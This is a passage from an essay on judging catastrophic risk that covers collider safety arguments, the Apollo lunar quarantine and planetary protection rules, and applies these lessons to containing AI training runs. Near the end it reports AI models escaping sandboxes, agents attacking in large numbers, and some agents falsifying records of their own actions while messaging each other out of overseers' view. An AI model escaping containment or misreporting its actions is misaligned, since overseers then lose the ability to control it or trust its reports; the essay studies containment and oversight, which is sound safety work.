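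The original reassurances look poor by comparison. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But they had calculated how long RHIC could run before their upper limit on the risk, 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per year, added up to one expected destruction of the Earth.

The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake, describing a risk limit of about one in 10,000 as a comfortable margin of error. Kent later guessed at the cause. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if RHIC's risk were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude about an AI model from clean sandbox tests.

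Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions after Kent's criticism, and their revised review did not try to say what risk would be acceptable. As Kent understood it, though, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version, and Brookhaven never sought approval again.

Alvaro De Rújula objected to Kent's measure, calling it "absurd" to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the global population. Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10<sup>−9</sup> a year. Kent replied that one unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to impose another on people who have not agreed to it.

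In the collider's defence, these limits are only upper bounds, so the true risk could be far lower. Kent accepted that it was exactly zero if current theory was right. His objection refutes the claim that the cosmic-ray limits were enough by themselves, but it does not weaken the theoretical case against strangelets.

### Why survival proves less than it seems

Cosmic-ray arguments also suffer from survivorship bias. People can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed, so even if catastrophes were common, its inhabitants would look back on billions of years without one. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) pointed out that the Earth's long survival therefore gives a false sense of security.

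A partial remedy for strangelets and black holes is to look at objects whose destruction would have left the Earth alone. The other planets and many very old stars are intact. This does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of empty space. It would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it before it reached and killed them.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to put an upper limit on the rate of vacuum decay by using the Earth's age. They reasoned that if space were often sterilised, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached their region. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that natural catastrophes happen at most once per billion years. Jaffe and colleagues had suggested that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times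 as often as colliders do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10<sup>−12</sup> a year.

Kent disputed this as well in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. Kent observed that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it forms, so a late formation date is not evidence about the rate. Kent also noted that, on conservative assumptions, nature might trigger these events only ten times as often as colliders do, which would weaken the limit a hundredfold.

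The first objection seems right for strangelets and asteroids, which cannot destroy a planet before it exists. It is weaker for vacuum decay, because a habitable planet could never form in a region of space that had already decayed. But the episode gives reason to be wary of very small probability estimates. RHIC had been running for about five years before anyone published a correction for survivorship bias, and one step in that correction was disputed.

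### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The best of the collider arguments came in 2008, for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Jaffe and colleagues had dismissed black holes at RHIC because gravity between colliding particles is far too weak to form one. But by the time the LHC was ready to start, some theorists were proposing extra dimensions of space that would make gravity much stronger at short distances. If they were right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

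Most physicists expected such black holes to evaporate at once by emitting particles, a process Stephen Hawking had predicted and now called Hawking radiation. But no one had observed it, and theorists had suggested using colliders to test the prediction, so a safety case could hardly assume the prediction was correct.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave the usual reasons to expect black holes to evaporate, then asked what would happen if those reasons were wrong. A stable black hole made in a collider would usually start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would also make charged black holes, which would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun. Both bodies have survived, which shows that charged black holes are harmless. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, although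 both processes follow from similar quantum principles.

Giddings and Mangano assumed that the LHC could make stable black holes. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay, so they studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones. The risk depended on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar form. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a trapped black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed dense stars known to be more than a billion years old.

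The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies at every distance. Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they chose the worse assumption, such as the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They concluded that there was no significant risk.

The calculations still relied on some assumptions. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) states in a note that its comparison with cosmic rays assumes special relativity, which few physicists would question. The result also applied only to a machine of a certain energy. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the safety analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*. Dar and colleagues had earlier found that their safety margin for heavy-ion collisions was about 50,000 times smaller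 at the LHC than at RHIC.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mangano once described the risk as below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because a calculation gives the probability of disaster assuming the calculation is right.

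Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The calculated risk is P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, but a decision-maker needs P(X). The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so the two cases add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives the full formula:

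P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report states a risk of 10<sup>−9</sup>. A reader thinks there is a 10<sup>−3</sup> chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10<sup>−3</sup> chance of disaster if it is:

P(X) = (10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Replacing 10<sup>−9</sup> with Mangano's 10<sup>−40</sup>, or even with zero, would barely change the total. Past a certain point, a developer gains nothing by calculating a smaller number and should instead make the argument more reliable.

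A 10<sup>−3</sup> chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The supernova argument for RHIC took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of failure. Kent's paper on careless risk figures gave the expected number of deaths as 120,000 instead of 60,000 until a correction in 2015.

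Ord and colleagues divide such flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, is their example of a faulty model. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, a fuel ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

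These physicists were experts in a mature field, working on a test they knew to be dangerous, and they were still wrong by a factor of two to four. An equally large error in LA-602's energy budget could have eliminated its safety factor at the highest temperatures. It helps to have more than one argument in such cases. Here the conclusion would probably still have held, because no bomb could reach those temperatures.

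If a second argument also has a 10<sup>−3</sup> chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first's, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the worked example then drops from one in a million to about two in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's case gets much of its strength from combining independent arguments. But independence is hard to achieve. Kent noted that the cosmic-ray limits for RHIC relied on some of the same theory as the arguments they were meant to support.

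The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the risk if the safety argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. An experiment may still be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance of being flawed. To stay within that limit, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for assuming that it was. Many physicists would have put it far lower, and the formula cannot determine which estimate is right.

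Critics also complained that such reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They conceded that their argument might be wrong, but even a reader who gave it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the reported probability from 10<sup>−9</sup> to about 10<sup>−7</sup>.

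### Laws and precedents for a training run

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could compare energy gained with energy lost because the laws of physics determine both, whatever the bomb's designers intend. Nobody knows of a similar law that limits what a trained model will try to do, or how well it will do it. Scaling laws are patterns fitted to earlier training runs, and they forecast a model's prediction error rather than its behaviour.

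A frontier training run also has no good natural precedent. The cosmic-ray argument works because collisions in nature occur at higher energies and in far greater numbers than those in the machine. Iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon some 10<sup>16</sup> times for every collision planned at RHIC. By contrast, the record of escaped models consists of a handful of episodes. Human intelligence is a partial precedent, but no human has worked as tens of thousands of copies at once, as the agents in the July attack did. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit explicitly excludes disasters that become possible only with new technology.

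The burden of proof matters more without a law or a precedent. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, taken from commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in ten million flights. Even this limit is lax by Kent's measure, because a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

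Buhl and colleagues used the same figure, one in ten million a year, in their sketch of a safety case. The formula shows how hard that figure would be to support. If a developer's argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below one in 10,000. One in a thousand is also far too low for recent arguments about containing AI, given that OpenAI's August controls failed within weeks. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten, the risk given a flaw has to be below one in a million, and no one has evidence for a risk anywhere near that low.

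Physics governs some of the barriers around a model. If the model has no network connection, a developer can make a nearly physical argument that it is contained, provided that the argument also covers the people and equipment that move between the isolated system and the outside.

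## How Apollo's lunar quarantine was designed and why it leaked

In the 1960s NASA faced the risk that astronauts might bring microbes back from the Moon. Physicists had been able to calculate whether a bomb would ignite the air, but nobody could calculate this risk. No law of biology ruled out lunar microbes, and nobody could test lunar soil for them until someone had brought some back. NASA therefore relied on containment, planning to keep the astronauts, their spacecraft and their rocks behind barriers until tests had shown that they were harmless.

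### A danger nobody could rule out

The Space Science Board, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences that advised NASA, warned in February 1960 that samples from the Moon could contaminate the Earth. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg raised the same danger that year, as did the astronomer Carl Sagan in 1962. Sagan thought it extremely unlikely that harmful lunar organisms existed, but argued that they might "multiply explosively" on Earth and that it would be irresponsible to take any risk. According to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), NASA paid little attention until April 1963, when Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about the threat at a budget hearing.

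Scientists and officials from several government agencies met in July 1964 to discuss back contamination, in which a returning spacecraft brings extraterrestrial organisms to Earth. They feared that lunar organisms might kill life on Earth directly, or might flourish and crowd it out as crabgrass takes over a lawn. They also warned that "negative data will not prove that extraterrestrial life does not exist". A reader at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside that sentence, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (William Compton, 1989), NASA's history of the lunar missions.

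The reader had a point, since the same sentence would justify a quarantine against anything imaginable. But biologists knew that microbes exist and that some survive harsh conditions, and a spacecraft could carry them to Earth.

Elbert King, a geologist in Houston, made a better argument in September 1965. He told public health officials that the Moon's surface was sterile because it had no air or water and was exposed to intense solar radiation and extreme temperatures, so only samples from deeper down needed strict isolation. James Goddard, head of the government's Communicable Disease Center, asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing survived anywhere on the Moon, perhaps in sheltered places. Nobody could, so Goddard insisted on a strict quarantine even if it cost $50 million. The officials added that the astronauts could not enter the United States if NASA handled them as it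 had handled earlier crews.

King was right about the Moon. Like the collider physicists, he relied on conditions that held whether or not anyone ran the experiment, but he could not show that they held everywhere. After the meeting, Owen Maynard, a senior engineer in Houston, told his staff to assume they were "morally obligated to prevent any possible contamination of the earth".

Other geologists resisted because they wanted to study the rocks quickly and keep them unspoiled, while biologists wanted to quarantine them and use some up in tests. The two groups needed opposite kinds of building. A clean room keeps dirt out by holding its air at a higher pressure than the air outside, so that leaks blow outwards, while a quarantine laboratory holds its air at a lower pressure, so that leaks blow inwards. NASA's plans grew from a clean room ten feet square in February 1964 to a laboratory of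 86,000 square feet by October 1965.

The Public Health Service first wanted an isolated station to clear the lunar samples before they entered the country, but eventually accepted a laboratory in Houston. Scientists have since revived the idea of a remote site. EarthSky's *A quarantine facility on the moon?* (2026) reports a proposal to put one on the Moon.

Some members of Congress questioned the laboratory's cost and location, but none would publicly oppose protecting the Earth from lunar germs. In March 1966 George Mueller, NASA's head of crewed spaceflight, testified that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million. At a later hearing he put it at one in a billion and credited the estimate to biologists. The estimate had fallen tenfold before anyone had tested lunar soil. Both figures seem to have been guesses, like Arthur Compton's three in a million for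 the first atomic test.

### A committee that NASA could veto

In 1966 the agencies set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, with members from the Public Health Service, the Departments of Agriculture and the Interior, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA. NASA had proposed an advisory committee, but the regulators insisted on removing the word "advisory" from its title. Their demand had legal backing because the Public Health Service could make and enforce rules to keep communicable diseases out of the country.

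The regulators gave up most of this power in August 1967, after more than 18 months of negotiation. They agreed to take no action that might affect the lunar programme, such as refusing to let the astronauts back in, unless the agencies on the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination recommended it unanimously. NASA was one of those agencies, so it had a veto. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, unless the action was necessary for the safe conduct of the mission. Carter notes that NASA could have stretched this exception to cover almost anything. The committee's *Quarantine Schemes for Manned Lunar Missions* also lists eleven main members, six of whom were NASA employees.

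The committee still had some influence because it could refuse to certify the laboratory, which would have publicly embarrassed NASA. In April 1969 its chairman, David Sencer, told NASA that the regulators could not certify the laboratory without drastic changes. NASA quickly put a forceful senior manager, Richard Johnston, in charge of making them.

### From the lunar surface to the Pacific

The quarantine began on the Moon, where the astronauts sealed their samples in airtight boxes and brushed dust off their suits. NASA also wanted them to take off the suits and seal them in bags inside the lunar module, the small craft that carried the crew to and from the surface. The Apollo 10 crew, who had tested the module in lunar orbit, advised against this because a man struggling out of a suit in the cramped cabin might hit something fragile, such as a window. The committee accepted their advice.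 When Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin took off their helmets, they were directly exposed to the dust on their suits, and Armstrong reported that the dust smelled faintly of wet gunpowder.

Michael Collins waited in orbit in the command module, which would carry all three men back to Earth. While Armstrong and Aldrin moved across from the lunar module, the crew kept the pressure higher in the command module so that air flowed towards the lunar module and carried dust away. On the way home, they were to vacuum the cabin while its air circulated through lithium hydroxide canisters. The canisters were designed to absorb carbon dioxide, but NASA's tests suggested that they would also trap particles the size of bacteria during the 63-hour journey.

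The committee concluded that the astronauts might still be carrying microbes at splashdown but that the cabin air probably would not contain any. This reasoning was flawed because an infected astronaut would have kept breathing microbes into the air until the hatch opened. Some dust also got through. A film magazine that Aldrin had dropped on the lunar surface blackened a technician's hand in Houston.

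### Why NASA opened the hatch at sea

The Apollo command module could land only in water. The committee wanted a crane to lift it onto the deck of the recovery ship with the crew still sealed inside. The astronauts could then walk through a plastic tunnel into an isolation trailer.

NASA's recovery engineers refused, saying that the spacecraft was too heavy to lift with the crew aboard. They feared it would fall and injure the men. Their concern about accidents at sea was reasonable, since the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when his capsule sank after an earlier mission. In April 1969 NASA studied whether it could strengthen the spacecraft's lifting ring, but still judged the lift too dangerous.

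The crew could not wait in a sealed cabin because they needed fresh air. After splashdown, a ventilation system drew air through the cabin and blew it outside. The committee asked for a filter over the outlet, with an extra fan if necessary. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the engineers objected that a filter would restrict the airflow too much and that fitting one to a floating spacecraft would endanger the recovery swimmers. Deke Slayton, who managed the astronauts, said that carbon dioxide would rise to dangerous levels and that the cabin would become intolerably hot within ten to twelve minutes.

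NASA proposed instead to have a swimmer open the hatch, throw in three biological isolation garments (coveralls with respirators), and close it. The astronauts would put them on, reopen the hatch and climb into a raft. TIME's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?*, published before the landing, pointed out that organisms could escape through the vent and each time the hatch opened. Martin Alexander, a microbiologist at Cornell University, told the magazine that he had heard people connected with Apollo call the quarantine a sham.

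Wolf Vishniac, a biologist representing the National Academy of Sciences on the committee, argued that opening the spacecraft at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. "The Apollo Program is moving at a pace which we can not stop," he wrote. Sencer protested to NASA's administrator that the plan "violates the concept of containment". The committee had considered asking for a delay, but decided to accept the risk on the first mission if the crew kept the cabin clean, and to demand a filter on later ones. It approved the recovery plan by telephone on 19 May, two months before launch.

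The first mission needed the filter more than the second, because people knew least about lunar dust at that point. If the dust was dangerous, a filter on the second mission would have come too late.

The engineers had genuine safety reasons, but they were weighing a familiar danger to three men against a speculative danger to everyone. Kent's measure, expected deaths, puts the two on the same scale. The world had about 3.6 billion people in 1969, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to 3.6 expected deaths. Suppose that lifting the closed spacecraft had a 5% chance of killing all three astronauts, or 0.15 expected deaths. The lift would have been worth the risk if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about one twenty-fourth. These figures are little better than guesses, but they support the committee's plan unless the organisms would have escaped later anyway.

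Apollo 11 splashed down on 24 July 1969. Swimmers disinfected the area around the capsule's vents and hatch. After the astronauts had left the raft, the swimmers disinfected and sank it. The astronauts' respirators would let through 200 of every million particles 0.3 micrometres across. Their garments probably leaked too, because the astronauts found salt water inside them. The committee nonetheless concluded that there had been no break in containment.

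A helicopter took the astronauts to the aircraft carrier USS *Hornet*, where they entered the mobile quarantine facility, a converted travel trailer. Fans kept the air pressure inside lower than outside, and a filter cleaned the outgoing air. The main weakness was the short walk from the helicopter across the deck, which sailors then disinfected. A major leak would have forced the ship to stay at sea for the rest of the quarantine, but nobody detected one. A cargo plane flew the trailer from Hawaii to Houston with the astronauts still inside.

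### Torn gloves in Houston

The Lunar Receiving Laboratory kept lunar material behind two barriers, sealed cabinets and the room around them. Technicians handled the material through rubber gloves. The cabinets were at a lower pressure than the room, and the room was at a lower pressure than the air outside, so air should have leaked inwards at both barriers. Air passed through filters on its way into the cabinets, then through an incinerator and more filters before it went outside, according to NASA's *Apollo Lunar Quarantine Program*, a set of slides by two people who had worked on the program.

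Geologists wanted the sample boxes opened in a vacuum like the Moon's, so engineers built a vacuum chamber with gloves. Outside air pressed on the gloves with about ten tonnes of force per square metre. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) traces many of the laboratory's worst problems to this chamber and concludes that the vacuum did no particular good.

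NASA knew about many of the faults before the launch. The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot (2023) reconstructed them from archives in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*. According to CTV News' account of his work, *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms*, an examination in October 1968 found 82 problems, and a review in December found about 140. In a month-long rehearsal the following March, no section of the laboratory finished its work without a break in containment.

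John Hodge, who led the December review, suggested testing the laboratory with the microbe that causes Q fever, a disease that rarely kills but can incapacitate people for days. NASA's managers objected strongly, and the committee also advised against the test, because an escape could have sickened much of Houston. They were about to rely on the laboratory to contain an unknown disease even though they didn't trust it with a known one that was rarely fatal.

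*Where No Man Has Gone Before* records that the committee certified the laboratory on 5 June. The managers of each test area also had to certify that it was ready, but nobody inspected the laboratory to verify that they had made the requested changes. The last manager signed less than 24 hours before splashdown. By then the astronauts were on their way home, so a refusal could not have kept lunar material from reaching Earth.

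On 1 August a glove in the vacuum system ruptured and exposed two technicians. Four days later a leak in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, exposed four more. NASA's older history counts these six people, but Degroot found that 24 workers had to enter quarantine after exposure to lunar material, according to *Cosmic luck*, Scoles's 2023 article in The New York Times. Degroot wrote that the failures were "largely hidden from the public".

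According to NASA's slides, no incident compromised containment. That is defensible if quarantining the exposed workers counts as containing the leak, since the outer barrier existed to catch failures of the inner one. But it does not account for unreported leaks, and the National Research Council found that there were many. Many staff thought the Moon was obviously sterile. They also knew that NASA had opened the spacecraft at sea, which made strict precautions in Houston seem less worthwhile, so they became careless.

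The rules for medical emergencies were another weakness. Doctors could treat minor illnesses inside the laboratory, but they would have moved anyone who became critically ill to a hospital, whatever the cause. The rule covered even an astronaut dying of a lunar infection, the case NASA had built the laboratory to contain. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* notes that no one seems to have contested this rule, which may show how little danger people saw.

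### Mice, oysters and 35 kinds of plant

The astronauts could leave after about 21 days if they stayed healthy, or if doctors attributed any illness to a non-infectious or terrestrial cause. The committee chose this period because most disease agents on Earth cause symptoms within 21 days. Some, such as rabies and leprosy, often take longer, and nobody could know how long a lunar disease would take. The astronauts left on the evening of 10 August without any sign of infection. Tests on the lunar samples were still running, so the committee recommended further medical surveillance.

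The first plan for these tests covered many species and needed a lot of lunar material. Vishniac proposed looking only for infectious organisms that were a clear danger to the Earth, which made the tests simpler. The committee agreed to concentrate on a few well-understood species. It estimated that it would need 1.2 kilograms of material, 5% of the expected 24.

*Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*, by Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues, describes four kinds of test that staff ran, in varying forms, after several missions.

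| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures | Lunar material in nutrient media at four temperatures from 4°C to 55°C, each in three gas mixtures | No lunar organisms grew |
| Viruses | Extracts added to animal and human cells, fertilised eggs and newborn mice | Nothing multiplied |
| Plants | 35 species exposed as seeds, seedlings, spores, algae or tissue | No infections, and some plants grew better |
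| Animals | 15 species exposed through food, water or injection | No infections, but some minor and temporary ill effects |

The virologists checked that their tests would react to known viruses, because a test that cannot give a positive result is worthless. Other results were harder to interpret. Large numbers of oysters died after Apollo 11 and Apollo 14, in both exposed and unexposed groups. The deaths gave no sign that lunar material was to blame, but they could easily have hidden a modest harmful effect. An extract from a mixture of two Apollo 11 core samples killed every microbe species exposed to it. Staff could not reproduce the effect with other parts of the cores and never found the cause.

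The committee's release rules show that it worried more about false alarms than about missing a lunar disease. The "validity constraints" in those rules include three safeguards against mistaking a chemical poison or an Earth microbe for a lunar disease, but none against missing a real one.

### The rule of three

The formula that limited what clean sandbox tests could show applies to lunar dust as well. If each exposure has the same independent chance *p* of causing an infection, the 95% upper limit on *p* after *n* harmless exposures is the value that solves:

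(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean exposures, the true infection rate could still be as high as 1%.

The approximation fails for very small groups, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% for three healthy astronauts. For the nine astronauts quarantined after Apollo 11, 12 and 14, the limit is still 28%. Staff examined 48 lunar samples from six landing sites and found no life, but up to about 6% of similar samples could still have contained organisms that the tests would detect. To support Mueller's figure of one in a hundred million, NASA would have needed 300 million clean trials.

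Even these limits are too favourable, because the trials were not independent. Injecting 300 mice with the same dust gives 300 chances to detect a microbe in that dust, but provides no information about soil a mile away. The tested portion was also small. If all the microbes in a collection were in one small clump, a random 5% sample would miss them 95% of the time. The laboratory would have had a 95% chance of finding life only if about 60 clumps had been scattered through the collection.

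The rule also covers only effects that a test can detect. Cultures cannot reveal organisms that need food or temperatures that the lab did not provide, and a three-week quarantine cannot reveal a disease that takes three months to appear. No experiment on oysters in a tank could have shown whether a lunar organism would slowly crowd out the plankton in the sea, which was the crabgrass disaster that the 1964 conference had feared.

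NASA's advisers recognised that clean results from one part of the Moon might not apply to another. Early in 1970 the committee recommended ending the astronauts' quarantine. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the Space Science Board kept it for Apollo 13 because that mission was heading for the highlands, while the earlier ones had landed on the plains. NASA also kept it for Apollo 14 because the crew planned to bring back a deep core. The agency abandoned the quarantine in April 1971.

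### Why a harmless outcome did not validate the barrier

Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". A little probability explains why the harmless outcome says almost nothing about the barrier. Let *L* be the chance that the mission brought back dangerous organisms and *e* the chance that the barrier would let them out. The probability of a harmless outcome is then:

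1 − (*L* × *e*)

If *L* is one in a hundred million, even a completely useless barrier gives a harmless outcome 99.999999% of the time, so nobody could tell it from a perfect one by waiting to see whether anyone fell ill. The useful evidence came from failures in the barrier itself: torn gloves, leaking garments and an autoclave that sprayed the people it was meant to protect.

The National Research Council judged the quarantine a failure, concluding that any lethal lunar microbes would have infected the Earth in both the Pacific and Houston. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, told The New York Times that "we would have been toast" if the Moon had harboured organisms able to reproduce in the ocean (quoted in Deccan Herald's reprint, *Cosmic luck*).

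In NASA's defence, Taylor and colleagues report that most scientists and officials thought lunar life very improbable. Christopher Kraft, who led NASA's flight controllers, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". If *L* was tiny, the overall risk was tiny even with a poor barrier. But in that case King's argument about the harsh lunar surface justified the mission, rather than the quarantine, and NASA told the public that the quarantine would protect them.

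Partial containment can also reduce a risk. The scientists who met in 1964 doubted that anyone could contain a microbe indefinitely, but they hoped to delay its escape until someone found a countermeasure. The barrier would have worked better against some organisms than others. A germ that could live only in people might have stayed in the trailer with the astronauts, while one that thrived in seawater could have escaped at splashdown.

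Degroot argues that the flawed quarantine would have accelerated the release of lunar microbes. That is hard to accept if the alternative was no quarantine, though more plausible if it was a later, better-prepared mission. NASA resisted delay because it feared that the Soviet Union would reach the Moon first.

Partial barriers help much less when organisms have several ways out. Suppose the chance of escape was 50% at sea and, if nothing escaped there, 50% in Houston. The overall chance would be 75%. A perfect laboratory would reduce it only to 50%, because NASA's $15.8 million facility could not contain microbes that had already escaped into the Pacific.

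### When containment can certify a training run

Containment can justify certifying an activity only if the barrier has no planned openings while the hazard is inside. A training run can meet this condition more easily than Apollo could, because nobody's life depends on opening an AI sandbox. A developer can switch off the machines and lose only time and money. But companies train models to use them, just as NASA collected rocks for geologists to study, so the pressure to open the barrier will grow as the model becomes more useful.

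The barrier also needs a test against something at least as hard to contain as the hazard. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own training environment, it came closer to this standard than NASA did. But the model in a new frontier run will probably become better at escaping than any model available beforehand, so a test at the start only partly meets the standard. Developers can repeat the attack using each new checkpoint if they pause the run while they do so.

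People must be able to detect a leak even if it causes no harm, and they must have a reason to report it. Computers can log far more than Apollo's technicians could notice, so leaks from a training run could be much easier to detect. Developers in 2026 had not yet shown that they could detect them reliably, since OpenAI's staff missed the significance of early messages between agents and some agents falsified records of their own actions.

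Whoever certifies the barrier must decide while a refusal can still prevent exposure. The last Apollo managers to sign off did so too late to prevent it, but an AI developer can delay a training run or stop it at a checkpoint. Stopping in time is harder if the model can escape within hours and the developer takes days to notice.

If a run met all these conditions, containment could justify certifying the training even if nobody knew the new model's goals. Releasing the model would remove the barrier, so the developer would have to rely on tests of the finished model to certify its release. Passing those tests would rule out only the kinds of harm they could detect.

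## How planetary protection sorts missions and sets risk limits

NASA was still arguing about its lunar quarantine rules two months before Apollo 11 launched. Space agencies now settle most such questions years ahead by classifying each mission according to its destination and what it will do there. This practice, called planetary protection, covers back contamination and also forward contamination, in which a spacecraft carries Earth organisms to another body.

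The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains the rules. They are voluntary, but they guide states in complying with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires them to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and adverse changes to the Earth's environment. COSPAR (2024) reorganised the policy without changing its technical content. The current version, which COSPAR approved in November 2025 and published the following January (COSPAR, 2026), adds rules for icy bodies.

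COSPAR's policy aims to keep people safe and to protect research. A biologist who finds a microbe on Mars needs to know that it did not arrive on an earlier lander. Most of the policy's numerical limits are there to protect research, so they show the risk scientists will tolerate when the loss would be knowledge rather than lives.

### Five categories

A mission's category depends on its target body and its type. A spacecraft that orbits Mars is in Category III, one that lands there is in Category IV, and one that brings back rocks is in Category V as well.

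| Category | Missions | Main expectations before launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any one-way mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | No cleaning and no count of organisms |
| II | One-way missions to bodies of interest where the chance of harmful contamination is remote, such as Venus, the Moon and comets | A short plan and report, including where the spacecraft might crash |
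| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, of icy worlds | Fuller documents, clean-room assembly, a flight path that makes a crash unlikely, and fewer organisms aboard if necessary |
| IV | Landers and probes sent to the same bodies | All of this, plus counts of organisms, an analysis of the chance of contamination, and sterilisation of some parts if necessary |
| V | Any mission that returns samples to the Earth or the Moon | The rules for the outbound flight, plus containment if the return is "restricted" |

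COSPAR calls a chance of contamination "remote" if the target has no environment where Earth organisms could survive and replicate, or if the organisms are very unlikely to reach one. Scientists decide by consensus which celestial bodies qualify.

Before launch, the mission team writes a plan for meeting the rules and a report with evidence that it has met them. COSPAR also recommends that the team give whoever authorises the mission "a reasoned argument" that it will satisfy the policy's objectives. This is close to a safety case, which COSPAR lists as one acceptable way to support a calculated chance of contamination.

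### Spores on Mars and oceans under ice

The limits for Mars landers are counts of bacterial spores, a dormant form that withstands heat and drying. Any microbe that survives 15 minutes at 80°C and then grows in a laboratory dish within 72 hours counts as a spore. A lander that will not look for living organisms may carry up to 500,000 spores in total, with no more than 300,000 on its surfaces and an average of no more than 300 per square metre of surface. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* traces the 300,000 limit to NASA's two Viking landers of the 1970s, which each carried about that many spores before NASA sterilised them.

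If the lander will look for life, or will enter a region of Mars where Earth organisms could probably replicate, the limit falls to 30 surface spores. The team can apply this limit to the whole lander, or only to the relevant parts if they are protected against recontamination. Engineers start with a lander that meets the ordinary limit and apply a treatment known to kill all but one spore in 10,000. They then calculate how many spores remain rather than counting them.

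Orbiters can carry more organisms if their chance of hitting Mars is no more than 1% in the first 20 years after launch and no more than 5% in the next 30.

Icy worlds, such as Jupiter's moon Europa, may have oceans beneath their frozen surfaces. An orbiter or lander there must have less than a 10<sup>−4</sup> chance, over 1,000 years, of introducing a living Earth organism into a place warmer than −28°C. COSPAR chose that temperature because no known Earth organism replicates below it. The 2024 policy used liquid water as the criterion instead of temperature, but some brines stay liquid below −40°C and are uninhabitable.

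The 2026 policy also reversed the starting assumption for many of these bodies. Every icy world now belongs in Category III or IV unless the mission team shows a less than 10<sup>−4</sup> chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach a warm enough place within 1,000 years.

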